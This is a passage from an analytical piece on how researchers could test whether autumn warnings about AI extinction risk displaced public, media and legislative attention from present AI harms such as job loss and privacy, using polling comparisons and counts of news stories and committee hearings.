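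Testing for displacement requires answers to the same question about a present harm from before and after 8 September, which none of these figures provides. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, and that YouGov updates its tracker of workers' fears about automation only twice a year. Layoffs, new models and an election campaign could all change people's minds in six months.

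If a pollster repeated Gallup's question on jobs with about 2,000 people each time, before and after the warnings, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of roughly four points from 79%. That would be enough to show a large displacement of concern. But Gallup's figure had already been rising by about half a point a month. If it stayed level for six months, the warnings might have prevented a three-point rise, or the trend might have been about to end anyway.

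YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose in Britain around the time of the warnings. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes a later poll in which people were especially concerned about privacy and trust. So worry about extinction had not replaced those two present concerns, though they may have been stronger before.

A survey already under way on 8 September would be much more useful, because researchers could compare people who answered on the 6th or 7th with people who answered the same questions on the 10th or 11th. Little else would have changed in between. The main danger would be that late respondents differ from early ones.

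YouGov found that fear of extinction from AI has grown since 2023 among American liberals but not among conservatives. If the September warnings also affected mainly liberals, and such warnings reduce concern about present harms, then liberals' worry about jobs should have grown more slowly than conservatives'. This comparison is valid only if worry about jobs would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups. Trump's remarks make that doubtful, because they could have lowered conservatives' concern about all AI risks.

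None of these comparisons would measure what happened in newsrooms or legislatures. Mollick's complaint in November was largely about news coverage. He told Mills that journalists were neglecting what happens between workers and managers inside companies. Yet most of that interview was about jobs, schools and how firms use AI, even though it began with a question about extinction. Researchers could check how typical that is by counting stories about AI at work in the months before and after September, and noting how many of the later ones also mention extinction.

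The effect on legislation will take longer to judge. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced models. The bill will take up almost no committee time unless it gets a hearing. If it does, researchers can check the committee's schedule to see whether the hearings took time from bills on deepfakes and job loss or from subjects unrelated to AI.
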